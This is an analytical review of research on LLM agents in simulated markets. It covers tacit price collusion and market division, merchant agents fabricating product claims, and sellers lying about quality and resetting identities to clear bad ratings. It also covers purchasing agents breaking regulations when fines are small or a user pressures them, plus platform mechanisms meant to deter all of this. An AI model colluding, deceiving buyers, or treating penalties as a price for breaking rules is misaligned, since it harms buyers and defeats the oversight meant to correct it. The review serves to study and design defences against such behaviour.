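Sellers can cooperate without exchanging messages, and their cooperation can hurt buyers. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 periods. Each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit, and could leave notes for itself. It was told to maximise long-run profit, and its instructions did not mention collusion.

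The researchers tested two sets of instructions in 21 runs each, and prices settled above the competitive level under both. One set mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually leads to more sales. The other instead repeated the goal of maximising profit, and it led to higher prices and nearly the profit a monopolist would make. A business could therefore make its agent more collusive through wording that looks harmless.

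Reasoning about price wars was part of the cause of the high prices. Fish and colleagues reset runs to an early period and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The agents also tended to respond to a rival's price cut by lowering their own prices for several periods, which makes undercutting less attractive. The 2026 version of the paper reports that the main results still hold with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting.

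Agents can also collude by dividing up a market instead of competing for it. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that chose how much of several goods to sell did this, again without being told to.

Real sellers may use different models, so *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested markets of four sellers running on the cheapest versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek. Each combination had 20 runs of 200 periods. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. The table gives the average price and the share of the possible gain from collusion that sellers captured, where 0% is competitive profit and 100% is monopoly profit.

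| Sellers' models | Average price | Share of collusive gain |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| Two Claude, two Gemini | 2.08 | 92% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

The GPT sellers made less than competitive profit because they charged too much, so buyers did not benefit from their low score. Mixing models did not reliably prevent collusion. The average gain was 31% across all the mixed markets and 40% in markets with a single model, a difference that could be due to chance.

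These high prices may not reflect much strategy. Lee set every model's reasoning to the lowest level available. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, both above the monopoly price, before prices fell. After the first 30 periods, each model lowered its own price in response to a new undercut only about one time in five. Some of the apparent collusion could therefore be inertia, though buyers pay the same price either way.

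In mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini tended to keep prices high, but its rivals charged a few cents less and took more of the sales.

### Mediating the choice of agent

In the bargaining arms race, the harm comes from the principals' choice of agents, made before the agents meet. *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz's 2026 version of the "AI Mediators" proposal, therefore treats that choice as a separate game, in which the principals choose among models, prompts and tools. A mediator, such as the platform, tries to change which agents they choose.

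In one example, two principals each choose between a cheap and an expensive model for negotiating a contract. The second can also buy a market-price tool, which makes the negotiation more efficient but also gives that side more bargaining power. These are three of the eight possible outcomes:

| Choices | Principal 1 | Principal 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cheap, with the tool | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
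| Both expensive, no tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
| Both cheap, no tool | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

Without a mediator, the principals end up in the top row, although both would be better off in the middle one. If the platform bans the tool, they move to the bottom row, which has the highest total. But the second principal loses 0.05 from the ban, so it would have a reason to object.

A mediator can also use payments, sometimes without spending anything. Suppose two principals need to use the same message format, but the first prefers A and the second prefers B. Each gets 5 if both use its favourite, gets 3 if both use the other's, and loses 2 if the formats don't match. The platform promises a bonus of 8 to either principal if it uses A while the other uses B. A is then the better choice for each principal whatever the other does, so both use A and the platform never pays. A fairer option is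 to toss a coin and recommend one format to both, which gives each an average of 4. A platform can also influence choices through the information it releases, for instance about what users want.

Madmon and Tennenholtz tested the idea on data from bargaining between 13 models. Restricting both principals to certain Gemini models raised their combined payoff by 11.26%. Recommending pairs of models, and giving the principals vouchers if both followed the recommendation, raised it by 29.6%. The vouchers cost about 10% of the original combined payoff. But the restriction worked only because it excluded Gemini 1.5 Flash. With that model available, the principals could have settled on a worse outcome than they would have had without any restriction. A mediator therefore needs good data on how the models perform against one another, and new models would soon make that data out of date.

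One objection to mediation is that markets may correct themselves and a mediator may ban useful tools. Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that some markets need no mediation and call for methods to identify those that do. It is also difficult to decide whose payoffs to count. A mediator that maximised the combined profit of Lee's four sellers would steer them towards the monopoly price. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest including affected outsiders as players in the model, which here would mean counting the buyers' losses.

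## Can platform rules make deception and collusion unprofitable?

An operator that can't choose which agents take part can still change how profitable their actions are. The $200 fine in the laptop sale worked only because the operator caught every lie. Experiments from 2026 test rules that rely less on the operator to find liars. In one simulated market, sellers stake money on their claims and buyers check them. In another, a neutral party carries out trades so that neither side can cheat. Collusion needs a different approach, because buyers seldom have the evidence to report it.

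### Staking money on a claim

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built a simulated market called TruthMarketTwin, where ten seller agents and ten buyer agents traded for ten rounds. Each seller decided whether to make high- or low-quality goods and which quality to advertise. Buyers saw the advertised quality and the seller's past ratings, but learned the true quality only after paying. The platform set the prices, so sellers could exploit buyers only by lying about quality.

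A high-quality item cost $4 to make, sold for $8 and was worth $12 to a buyer. A low-quality item cost $2 to make, sold for $3 and was worth $4. One version of the market had only ratings. In the other, a seller could also attach a "truth warrant" to a listing by putting $8 in escrow to back a claim of high quality. A buyer who received a low-quality item could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the $8.

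| Sale | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| High quality, described honestly | 4 | 4 |
| Low quality, described honestly | 1 | 1 |
| Low quality, described as high | 6 | −4 |
| Same lie with a warrant, challenged | −2 | 3 |

If buyers challenge a share p of the false sales that carry a warrant, such a sale earns the seller 6 − 8p on average. An honest high-quality sale earns 4, so lying earns less than honesty once buyers challenge more than a quarter of these false sales.

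Challenging a false listing turns a buyer's $4 loss into a $3 gain. To spot one, the buyer's agent only has to compare what arrived with what the listing promised, without understanding the seller's motives. Even an agent that isn't sure should challenge if it thinks the chance of a lie is above one in eight, since it risks $1 to win $8.

The threshold is the extra profit from lying divided by the escrow, here 2/8. In the laptop sale, a lie earns $150 more than honesty, so a $600 escrow would give the same threshold. A larger escrow deters lies even when buyers challenge them less often, but it also ties up more of honest sellers' money and gives dishonest buyers more to gain from false complaints. With an $8 escrow and a $1 fee, a buyer could profit from challenging honest sellers if the platform wrongly upheld more than one in eight of those challenges.

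Challenging one false sale in four is enough to remove the advantage of lying if the seller can make as many items of either kind as it likes. But sellers in the experiment had a budget of $18 per round, enough for nine low-quality items or only four high-quality ones. Each dollar spent on honest high-quality goods earns $1, while a dollar spent on falsely described goods with a warrant earns (6 − 8p)/2, or 3 − 4p, where p is the share of false sales that buyers challenge. Lying therefore earns less than honesty only when buyers challenge more than half of the false sales.

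Warrants were also optional. A seller that lies without one earns the full $6, and no buyer can challenge the claim. Lei and colleagues show that buyers can prevent this by declining any claim of high quality that has no warrant. An honest seller will then attach a warrant because it gets the escrow back, while a dishonest seller that attaches one should expect to lose $8.

Skilled buyers could also protect themselves without warrants. If they know that sellers gain by lying, they can refuse every claim of high quality and buy only goods advertised as low-quality. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described how a market can lose its good products in this way. In TruthMarketTwin, a seller would then make nine low-quality items per round and earn $9. Warrants would let careful buyers purchase high-quality goods again. The seller could then make four high-quality items and earn $16, as long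 as the escrow did not come out of its production budget, and its buyers would also gain $16 instead of $9.

### What sellers did when they could offer warrants

Lei and colleagues used GPT-4o for every agent and ran each condition five times. Each cell in the table gives the average per run with ratings only, then with warrants added. Buyers' gain is the value of the goods they received minus the price. For the last three rows, the researchers posted a message about financial pressure to the sellers' shared channel.

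| Message to sellers | False sales | Sellers' profit | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 → 14.0 | $1,234 → $1,625 | $776 → $1,485 |
| Higher platform fees | 7.4 → 0.0 | $1,506 → $1,584 | $1,432 → $1,584 |
| Price war | 9.8 → 8.0 | $1,449 → $1,530 | $1,351 → $1,450 |
| Loan payment due soon | 9.6 → 1.0 | $1,543 → $1,575 | $1,447 → $1,565 |

Without a pressure message, warrants cut false sales from 13% of all sales to 3%, and honest high-quality sales rose from 216 to about 365. Buyers and sellers both gained because high-quality goods create a much larger surplus. An earlier experiment with language-model sellers and human buyers, which Lei and colleagues cite, also found less cheating with warrants.

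Ratings alone gave sellers little reason to be honest, since buyers bought everything regardless of ratings. A seller that cared only about profit would have lied on every sale, so the GPT-4o sellers were much more honest than their incentives required. But in interviews during ratings-only runs, every seller said it would sell low-quality goods if the current round were the last. In 63% of answers, sellers said they would take a new identity to clear a bad record, and they reset their reputations about 11 times per run. The interviews offered only two answers to each question, so they are a rough measure of intent.

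The published totals suggest that no seller lost its escrow. With warrants and no pressure message, sellers made an average of 364.6 honest high-quality sales, 83.0 honest low-quality sales and 14.0 false ones. At full profits of $4, $1 and $6 per sale, these add up to exactly the $1,625.40 profit that Lei and colleagues report. Either the sellers who lied offered no warrant, or buyers failed to challenge them, or the totals leave out the penalties.

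If the totals are complete, the experiment shows that sellers lied less after reading about the penalty, but it gives little evidence of whether buyers' agents would enforce it. The buyers bought every item in this market too, so they did not enforce the penalty by refusing to buy. A correct profit calculation would have shown a seller that it could keep lying as long as it offered no warrant.

Warrants made no clear difference when sellers read about a price war. False sales averaged 8.0 with warrants and 9.8 without, but results varied so much between runs that the gap could easily be chance. Lei and colleagues attribute this weakness to a price war squeezing the profit from honest sales, but the platform's prices stayed fixed, so honest sales earned as much as before. The sellers were reacting to a message that did not affect their payoffs, which suggests that a rumour could weaken a penalty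 that is otherwise large enough to deter false sales.

The table shows an even larger difference in the market with only ratings, where false sales fell from 45.8 in the first condition to below 10 in all three conditions with a message. Sellers could write to one another in these three conditions. It is unclear whether they could in the first, because Lei and colleagues describe it both ways. The messages, the conversations between sellers or both may have reduced lying more than the warrants did. Lei and colleagues treat their results as evidence only of the direction of effects, which seems right for five runs with a single model from 2024.

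A platform that uses warrants doesn't need to monitor listings, but it must be able to establish what the buyer received. The simulation's software always had this information. A real marketplace could settle a dispute about a laptop's battery with a diagnostic test, if it could also tell whether the buyer had swapped the battery. Ruling on a claim that a contractor's work was careful would be much harder.

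### Trades that neither side can cheat on

A warrant punishes a seller after a bad sale. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compares such punishments with a rule that removes the opportunity to cheat. Its simulated market had 18 agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3, an open model. Each agent could make one of three goods. Making a unit lowered the agent's payoff by 1, and consuming a unit of either of the other two goods raised it by 3. An agent that made two units and swapped them for one unit of each of the other goods therefore gained 3 + 3 − 2 = 4.

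The agents, instructed to care only about their own gain, bartered for 200 rounds. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing in return. Ng and Shen also added saboteurs, simple programs that always cheated. There were four from round 51, eight from round 101 and sixteen from round 151, when they made up almost half the market.

Agents could always send messages and warn others about cheats. In separate runs, the researchers added one of these rules:

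- Mediation lets the two sides of a trade hand it to a neutral program. If both do so, the program exchanges the goods simultaneously, and neither side can cheat. If only one does, the program follows a rule that the agents voted for at the start, such as cancelling the trade. The service is free.
- Contracts bind two agents to deliver. An agent that breaks one pays the other 6.
- Sanctions let any agent pay 1 to take 3 away from another agent.
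- Judicial rulings let a victim pay 1 to file a complaint. An adjudicator checks the record of trades, and a guilty agent pays 5, of which the victim receives 3. An agent that files a false complaint pays a further 2.

The table shows how much the average honest agent gained in total over the rounds in each column.

| Rule | Rounds 1–50, no saboteurs | Rounds 151–200, sixteen saboteurs | All 200 rounds |
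|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Messages only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Judicial rulings | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Sanctions | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Honest agents gained 29% more with mediation than with messages alone, and their gains grew even as saboteurs arrived. They used the mediator for 57.8% of trades and never cheated when they traded directly with one another. Ng and Shen suggest that having a mediator available discouraged cheating even in trades that did not use it.

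Agents could also promise delivery by contract, but they were reluctant to sign. They drew up 4,817 contracts, rejected 723 and let 725 expire. Of the 3,330 contracts that came due, one side broke 708, or 21.3%. A penalty of 6 far exceeds the cost of 1 to make a unit, so breaking a small contract was usually a bad decision. Some agents may have misjudged what they could deliver, and saboteurs cheat regardless of the penalty. Honest agents risked a penalty when they signed a contract but risked nothing when they used the mediator.

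Agents completed 12,563 trades with messages alone, 8,330 with mediation and 2,717 with contracts, the fewest under any rule. They traded most with messages alone but gained more with mediation.

Honest agents did worse under sanctions or judicial rulings than with no formal rule. Ng and Shen say that agents left others to bear the cost of punishing cheats, and that filing fees deterred complaints. These explanations are incomplete. If agents had ignored the two rules, they should have done about as well as with messages alone, but they did much worse, even in the first 50 rounds, when there were no saboteurs. Honest agents may have wasted resources punishing one another, or the extra options may have distracted them from trading.

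Ng and Shen then attacked the mediated market with saboteurs run by a language model, trying six versions of the saboteurs' instructions to find the most harmful. Under the most effective version, the saboteurs sowed distrust between honest agents with insinuations nobody could check, and made offers they did not intend to honour. This cut honest agents' gains by 13.3%, from 1,556 to 1,350. Between rounds 51 and 100, trades among honest agents fell from 1,912 to 1,367.

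The market did not collapse, and honest agents' average gain stayed positive in every round. Their gains dipped whenever new saboteurs arrived, then recovered towards the earlier level within 10 to 20 rounds as honest agents learned to avoid the newcomers or insist on mediation.

All these figures come from single runs, which may differ a lot by chance. The first version of the attack raised honest agents' gains by 14%. Ng and Shen think these saboteurs helped by accident because they added trade, but if the increase was random variation, the 13.3% loss could be too. Mediation's 29% lead is more convincing, but the small difference between contracts and messages alone means little.

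A mediator doesn't need to know who is honest, but it must control the delivery of both goods and be able to recognise them. Recognising them was easy here because every unit was identical. In the laptop sale, a mediator could make sure the buyer pays and the seller ships, but the battery would still be worn, so the buyer would also need an inspection or a claim backed by escrow.

With mediation, agents still have to find partners, judge the terms of each trade, ignore baseless rumours and remember to use the mediator. The instructions in this experiment helped with the last task because they described mediation as the agents' strongest tool against cheating.

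Ng and Shen also tested an automated regulator, which warned, fined and eventually suspended agents that cheated too often. Honest agents gained about 7% more than with messages alone, and their gains were more evenly spread than under mediation. Ng and Shen adapted the regulator from an anti-collusion system that Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) describe in *Institutional AI: Governing LLM Collusion in Multi-Agent Cournot Markets via Public Governance Graphs*.

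### How firms gain by dividing a market

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested their system on Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the total determines the price. They used the market from *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, where agents had divided the products between themselves.

Two firms can each make products A and B. The price of each product is $100 minus half of the total quantity. The first firm can make A for $40 a unit and B for $50, and the second firm has the opposite costs. If the firms make q₁ and q₂ units of A, the first firm's profit on A is

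(100 − (q₁ + q₂)/2 − 40) × q₁

This is highest when q₁ = 60 − q₂/2. By the same method, the second firm's best quantity is q₂ = 50 − q₁/2. The firms are in equilibrium when both conditions hold, with the first making about 47 units and the second about 27. Product A then sells for $63.33. Product B works the same way with the firms' roles reversed, so each firm earns $1,444 per round from the two products.

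If each firm makes only the product it can make cheaply, its profit is highest, at $1,800, when it produces 60 units and sells them for $70 each. Buyers then pay more and get 60 units of each product instead of 73. Either firm could raise its profit to $2,000 for one round by also making 20 units of the other firm's product. But the other firm would probably retaliate, so two firms that think ahead may stay out of each other's markets without discussing it.

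Since a buyer's agent can't escape these prices on its own, the platform has to make market division less profitable for the firms.

### The governance graph

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call their approach Institutional AI. It centres on a governance graph, a public chart of the standings an agent can have and the events that move it between them. In the Cournot market, a firm starts as active and can then receive a warning, a fine and a suspension. The graph also lets a firm that changes its behaviour return to good standing.

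One program, called the Oracle, checks the firms' production figures every round. It looks for products that one firm dominates, firms that concentrate on one product, and firms whose quantities move together or stay too similar. These checks use fixed numerical thresholds and no language model. A second program, the Controller, applies the penalty that the graph prescribes and records it in a permanent log. Fines start at 35% of a firm's profit for the round and rise to 75% and then 100%. A suspended firm must stop production for several rounds.

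In a companion paper on the general framework, Pierucci and colleagues discuss how detailed such a graph should be. The simplest version, with only two standings, active and suspended, is easy to understand but treats a small anomaly the same as systematic manipulation. Cautious firms might then avoid legitimate competition, while bolder ones might accept an occasional suspension as part of doing business. More standings allow more proportionate penalties but make the system harder for agents to follow and for auditors to check.

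Sanctions deter collusion if

p × S ≥ G

where p is the chance that the platform detects collusion and imposes a penalty, S is the size of the penalty, and G is the extra profit from colluding. In the example above, G is 1,800 − 1,444, or $356 per round. A 35% fine on a profit of $1,800 costs the firm $630, so collusion stops paying if the chance of a fine is at least 56%. With a 100% fine, a 20% chance is enough.

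### A written prohibition compared with enforced sanctions

The experiment compared three conditions. In the first, firms had no rules about collusion. In the second, their prompts prohibited coordinating, dividing the market and restricting output, and warned that someone might monitor them, but firms faced no penalty for breaking these rules. In the third, the governance graph was in force. Each round, the firms received a notice with their own and their rival's standing, the behaviour the platform was monitoring and how to recover from a penalty.

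Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash against copies of themselves and against one another, giving six pairings and 90 runs in each condition. They scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), depending on how far the firms specialised and dominated individual products compared with the competitive equilibrium.

| Measure | No rules | Prohibition in the prompt | Enforced sanctions |
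|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Market concentration above the competitive level | 49% | 42% | 18% |

Cohen's d, a common measure of such differences, divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the results. Researchers usually call a value above 0.8 large. For the collusion score, d was 1.28 between enforced sanctions and no rules, and 1.21 between sanctions and the prohibition. The same calculation gives about 0.07 for the prohibition compared with no rules.

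Sanctions reduced the average score in all six pairings, but the prohibition had mixed effects. The prohibition lowered the score from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms used Grok-4 Fast, but the score rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when both used GPT-5 Mini. These results are consistent with Pierucci and colleagues' doubts about written instructions.

The threat of sanctions was not enough to make firms comply, and the platform had to use them often. Over the 90 runs, it issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and it took action in all but nine. It also rejected 244 requests for suspension because the suspicious behaviour had not lasted long enough.

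Firms received the sanctions and notices together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The notices told firms to make both products and avoid specialising, which is more specific than the prohibition's advice to compete independently. A firm might have followed the notices' advice even without a fine.

The collusion score can also miss collusion, because it measures how the firms divide production. The Oracle looks for much the same patterns. Suppose each firm makes 36 units of its cheap product and 24 of the other. The total is again 60 units of each product, so the price is $70, as high as under complete market division. Each firm earns $1,560, $116 more than in the competitive equilibrium. Yet the firms specialise less than in that equilibrium, so the run would score 0. The Oracle's checks for similar quantities might catch this arrangement, depending on the threshold.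 Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms could learn to get around fixed thresholds.

The firms' total profits were 16% lower with sanctions than with no rules, but fines may account for some of the difference, so how much buyers gained is uncertain. Prices and quantities sold would measure the benefit to buyers better.

To run such a system, the platform must know how much each firm produces and have a benchmark for competitive behaviour. In the experiment, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues could calculate the benchmark because they had set demand and the firms' costs. A real marketplace can see prices and sales, but sellers usually keep their costs private. If one seller supplies nearly all the laptops and another nearly all the phones, they may have divided the market, or each may have much lower costs for the product it sells. Fining them in the second case would push each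 to sell goods that the other can supply for less.

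## Do platform penalties work on agents that do not reason about them?

A penalty can fail even when the platform fines the right seller. Suppose a marketplace fines a seller $200 because his agent called a worn battery new. The fine prevents the next lie only if the agent notices the loss, traces it to the battery claim (not to weak demand, say), and remembers this when it writes another listing. An agent that starts every listing with an empty memory can't learn from the fine. The rule that the expected penalty must exceed the gain from cheating applies to an agent that compares the two. Penalties may therefore require some of the awareness they are meant to make unnecessary.

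### Merchants that lie despite instructions

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, studied merchant agents that wrote listings for products from the real catalogues of 3,350 brands. Each agent saw its rivals' listings and some of its product's true attributes, then published its own listing. An attribute the agent added counted as fabricated if nothing in the product's full record supported it.

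The agents ran on Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all older models. They were told to list only attributes the product had, but under competitive pressure the fabrication rate was still 63% to 80%. Yang and colleagues tried six wordings of the honesty instruction. In one test, a warning about complaints and penalties lowered the rate to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini, but Gemma stayed at 81% and Llama at 72%.

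The prompts also strongly encouraged agents to put sales ahead of honesty. One made beating competitors on attractiveness the agent's only objective. Another included an instruction to ignore generic disclaimers, which an agent could take to include the honesty instruction. The rates are therefore better evidence that sales instructions can override honesty instructions than of how often merchant agents lie in ordinary use.

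When language-model buyers chose between an honest listing and the same listing with false features added, they picked the false one at least 80% of the time. They saw only the listed attributes and prices, so even more careful buyers could not have detected the lie.

### A penalty based on complaints

The platform in this study can't check the claims either. It sees only complaints, some of them from satisfied buyers who complain by mistake. Yang and colleagues designed a penalty called CARP (Complaint-driven Adaptive Reputation Penalty) for this situation. Each seller has a reputation r between 0 and 1, which the platform displays as up to five stars, and a lower reputation means fewer sales. After each round, the platform subtracts this amount from r:

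c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

D is the seller's complaint rate, and τ is the highest rate the platform allows without a penalty. In the simulation, about 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, so τ is set at 7.5% to leave a margin above that. The "max" makes the penalty zero for any seller below τ, so a seller at 7% has no penalty. At 20%, the excess is 0.20 − 0.075 = 0.125.

The term 1 + λr increases the penalty for sellers with good reputations, because buyers examine their claims less closely and so complain less often about the same lie. Yang and colleagues assume that a misled buyer is 4.6 times as likely to complain about a seller with no reputation as about one with a perfect reputation. Setting λ to 3.6 offsets this difference. For a seller with r = 0.9, the term equals 1 + 3.6 × 0.9 = 4.24.

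The platform chooses c, the overall strength of the penalty. At a complaint rate of 20%, the seller with r = 0.9 loses 4.24 × 0.125 × c, or 0.53c. If c is 1, its rating drops from 4.5 stars to about 1.9, before the partial recovery that every seller gets each round.

Honest sellers kept all their sales under CARP, which forgives a certain level of complaints to allow for mistaken ones, but only 89% when Yang and colleagues removed that allowance. They kept 91% under a strong flat penalty and 96% under three established reputation rules.

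CARP can work without knowing whether any particular claim is true, but it needs two facts about the market that a platform may not have. One is how much less often buyers complain about trusted sellers. The platform can't observe this because it doesn't know which buyers were misled, so it has to assume a value for λ. The other is the rate of mistaken complaints, which the platform estimates from the sellers with the fewest complaints. That works if nearly honest sellers are the largest group. In a market full of agents like the ones in this study, even the least criticised sellers might be lying, and the platform would then treat too many complaints as mistaken.

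### Losing sales and learning from the loss

CARP can protect buyers in two ways. First, a lying merchant's rating falls, so the merchant reaches fewer buyers. This works even if the merchant never learns why, but only if a bad rating leads to lost sales. In the simulation, a formula ensures that it does, whereas the buyers in Lei and colleagues' market ignored ratings. A platform could avoid relying on buyers by placing low-rated sellers lower in its search results.

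It is unclear how much this first effect achieves alone. CARP produced the best combined result for buyers and honest sellers with all four models, but every merchant in that comparison also had help learning from its losses.

That help, called SPARC, has the second effect of making the merchant itself lie less. SPARC adds a note to the merchant's prompt after its reputation falls. To isolate the note's effect, Yang and colleagues compared four groups. Two received a placebo, a generic note of similar length, in the same rounds as the SPARC note. The placebo asked the merchant to review how it organised and worded its listings.

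| Does lying cost reputation? | Added note | Change in fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | (starting point) |
| No | Placebo | between a 2-point fall and a 4-point rise |
| Yes | Placebo | almost no further change |
| Yes | SPARC, with memory | down 57 and 62 points for the two open models, 17 and 34 for the two closed ones |

The last row uses the second as its baseline. The open models are Gemma and Llama, which fabricated the most when lying carried no penalty. The closed models are GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini.

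The third row is the most worrying result for anyone who relies on penalties. These merchants saw their star rating every round, and their instructions said that sales depended on it. Lying damaged their reputation, but they kept lying at almost the same rate.

Yang and colleagues conclude that SPARC makes merchants honest out of self-interest, since they lie freely when there is no penalty and hold back when lying reduces their sales. The evidence for this is incomplete. Besides asking the merchant to reflect, the note states that its last change is hurting its sales and tells it to reverse that change, which supplies the connection the merchant had failed to make. No group received this note without a penalty, so a merchant might have obeyed the instruction without caring about its sales.

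When a note giving the lesson appeared only after a drop in reputation, merchants resumed lying once their reputation recovered. When the note stayed in the prompt, the fabrication rate held steady at 20% for Llama and 16% for Gemma.

Explaining the rule in advance worked less well than SPARC. In another test, the prompt stated every round that unsupported claims lead to complaints, a lower reputation and fewer buyers. Merchants under the penalty then blamed a fall in sales or reputation on their own claims in 27% to 69% of their written explanations, but the fabrication rate stayed near 50%, compared with 6% to 31% under SPARC. The car negotiators in the Salesforce experiment showed a similar gap between what they understood and what they did.

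A platform can't edit the prompt of an outside seller's agent, but it can send a message naming the probable cause whenever the agent's rating drops. The seller's software may ignore the message. In the market-division experiment, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues combined fines with similar notices. The SPARC results suggest that the fines alone might have been less effective.

### A clumsy liar can do more harm than a clever one

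Yang and colleagues also told merchants that the platform forgives a certain level of complaints, and instructed them to lie just enough to stay below it, without revealing the exact number. A merchant that calculated this limit perfectly would never incur a penalty and would mislead about 2.3% of buyers. The language models misjudged the limit. They fabricated 47% to 77% of their added claims, ruined their reputations and misled 24% to 35% of buyers under CARP. The penalty therefore limits harm better when dishonest merchants understand how it works.

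The clever liar can mislead more buyers without being penalized as complaints become less informative. It can mislead 8.8% of buyers if only 30% of misled buyers complain, and 12.5% if 20% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake. The penalty stops working when misled buyers complain hardly more often than satisfied ones.

### When a role outweighs the payoffs

An agent's description of itself can also weaken an incentive. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) had four agents play an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen. Each chose between two actions, such as polluting or producing cleanly. In 41 scenarios the payoffs favoured the environmental actions, and everyone choosing them was an equilibrium. In the other 12, the equilibrium was for everyone to choose the harmful actions, such as polluting and buying cheap goods.

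The researchers varied what they told agents about their roles and incentives. Some agents received a description of their role's motives, while others learned only that they were players in a strategic game. Some saw a table of payoffs for all 16 combinations of actions, while others had to infer the incentives from a story.

In the 12 scenarios with a harmful equilibrium, agents with role descriptions almost never reached it, even when they were shown the payoffs. Removing the descriptions without showing the payoffs changed nothing. When the descriptions were removed and the payoffs were shown, Qwen2.5-7B reached the equilibrium in 65% of runs and Qwen2.5-32B in 90%, while Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B never reached it.

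Showing payoffs to agents without role descriptions had the opposite effect in the 41 environmental scenarios, where it often broke up the equilibrium.

| Model, without role descriptions | Equilibrium reached, payoffs hidden | Equilibrium reached, payoffs shown |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 96.1% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | 52.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 98.0% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.6% | 93.2% |

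Calculation probably explains little of the high rates in the first column, because the stories pointed towards the environmental choice anyway. Once the numbers appeared, three of the four models were much worse at finding actions that were best responses to one another.

These results may not carry over to current models. All four models tested are small open models from 2024 or earlier, and they played each game only once. The groups without role descriptions were also told to look for best responses, so the missing descriptions may not explain the whole difference. An outcome counted as an equilibrium only if all four agents chose their equilibrium actions, so a single activist who always campaigned could bring the equilibrium rate to zero.

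A fine changes payoffs, but the operator of an open marketplace doesn't write the agents' role descriptions. A seller might describe his agent as a tireless champion of the brand. If the agent follows that role regardless of payoffs, a fine that would deter a calculating seller may have no effect on the agent.

Penalties that agents impose on one another may work even less well. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, let small Qwen 2.5 models pay to punish others in a common-pot game. This option raises people's final-round contributions by about 12 tokens out of 20, but the agents' contributions fell by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. Models of several sizes tended to punish those who contributed more, so an agent that learned from its punishment would have learned to contribute less. The paper is a working draft, and its measure of who got punished was unstable.

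### When the agent treats the fine as a price

Other agents do weigh penalties, which creates a different problem. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested 12 models as purchasing agents for a company. A regulation required the company to use an environmentally certified supplier for purchases above $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400.

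When the prompt mentioned no penalty, Gemini 3 Flash always obeyed the rule. When the prompt described an unlikely audit and a $2,400 fine, compliance fell to 34%. With a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, it returned to 100%. A profit-maximising buyer would do the same if it treated the fine as the price of breaking the rule. With the unlikely audit and smaller fine, Gemma 4 31B fell from 100% to 48%, while GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash stayed at 100%. Each figure comes from at most 25 trials, but Gemini's fall is far too large to be chance.

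Okamoto and colleagues advise companies to leave the size of fines out of the prompt for models like Gemini. A company that picks its own model can do this, but an open marketplace deals with many models, and some may need a detailed notice before they respond to a penalty at all. A fine large enough to make cheating unprofitable is safer for both Gemini-like models and those that need more detail, since Gemini complied fully once complying was more profitable than cheating. Hoshino and colleagues likewise found that agents in matching markets act more like the self-interested agents of economic theory than people do, which they see as a reason to be strict about flaws in the rules.

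News of enforcement can also increase compliance. In a version with the small fine that only stated that a regulation existed, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time and Gemini 12%. These rates rose to 92% and 80% when the agents learned that another company had been fined. A marketplace could use this effect by publishing its penalties.

Pressure from the principal can undo these effects. With the same wording and fine, an employee's urgent deadline cut compliance to 9% or less in every model. Adding an instruction to obey the law regardless of the user's request restored full compliance only in Qwen 3.5 Flash. Okamoto and colleagues therefore call for checks on each transaction and human review of rushed requests. In this case, the purchasing system could block payments to uncertified suppliers.

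### Which controls need no understanding?

When a platform refuses a payment, the purchase stops whether or not the agent reasons about the rule. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) distinguishes between limiting the outcomes that agents can reach and giving them incentives to choose good ones. Only incentives depend on the agent's response, though some penalties protect buyers even if the agent does not respond. The table applies this to a seller's agent that lies about laptops and does not learn.

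| Control | What happens to buyers |
|---|---|
| A diagnostic tool fills in the battery's condition | They see the true condition |
| A mediator must handle every exchange | They receive a laptop for their money, possibly with a worn battery |
| The platform suspends the seller | They are safe from this seller until the suspension ends |
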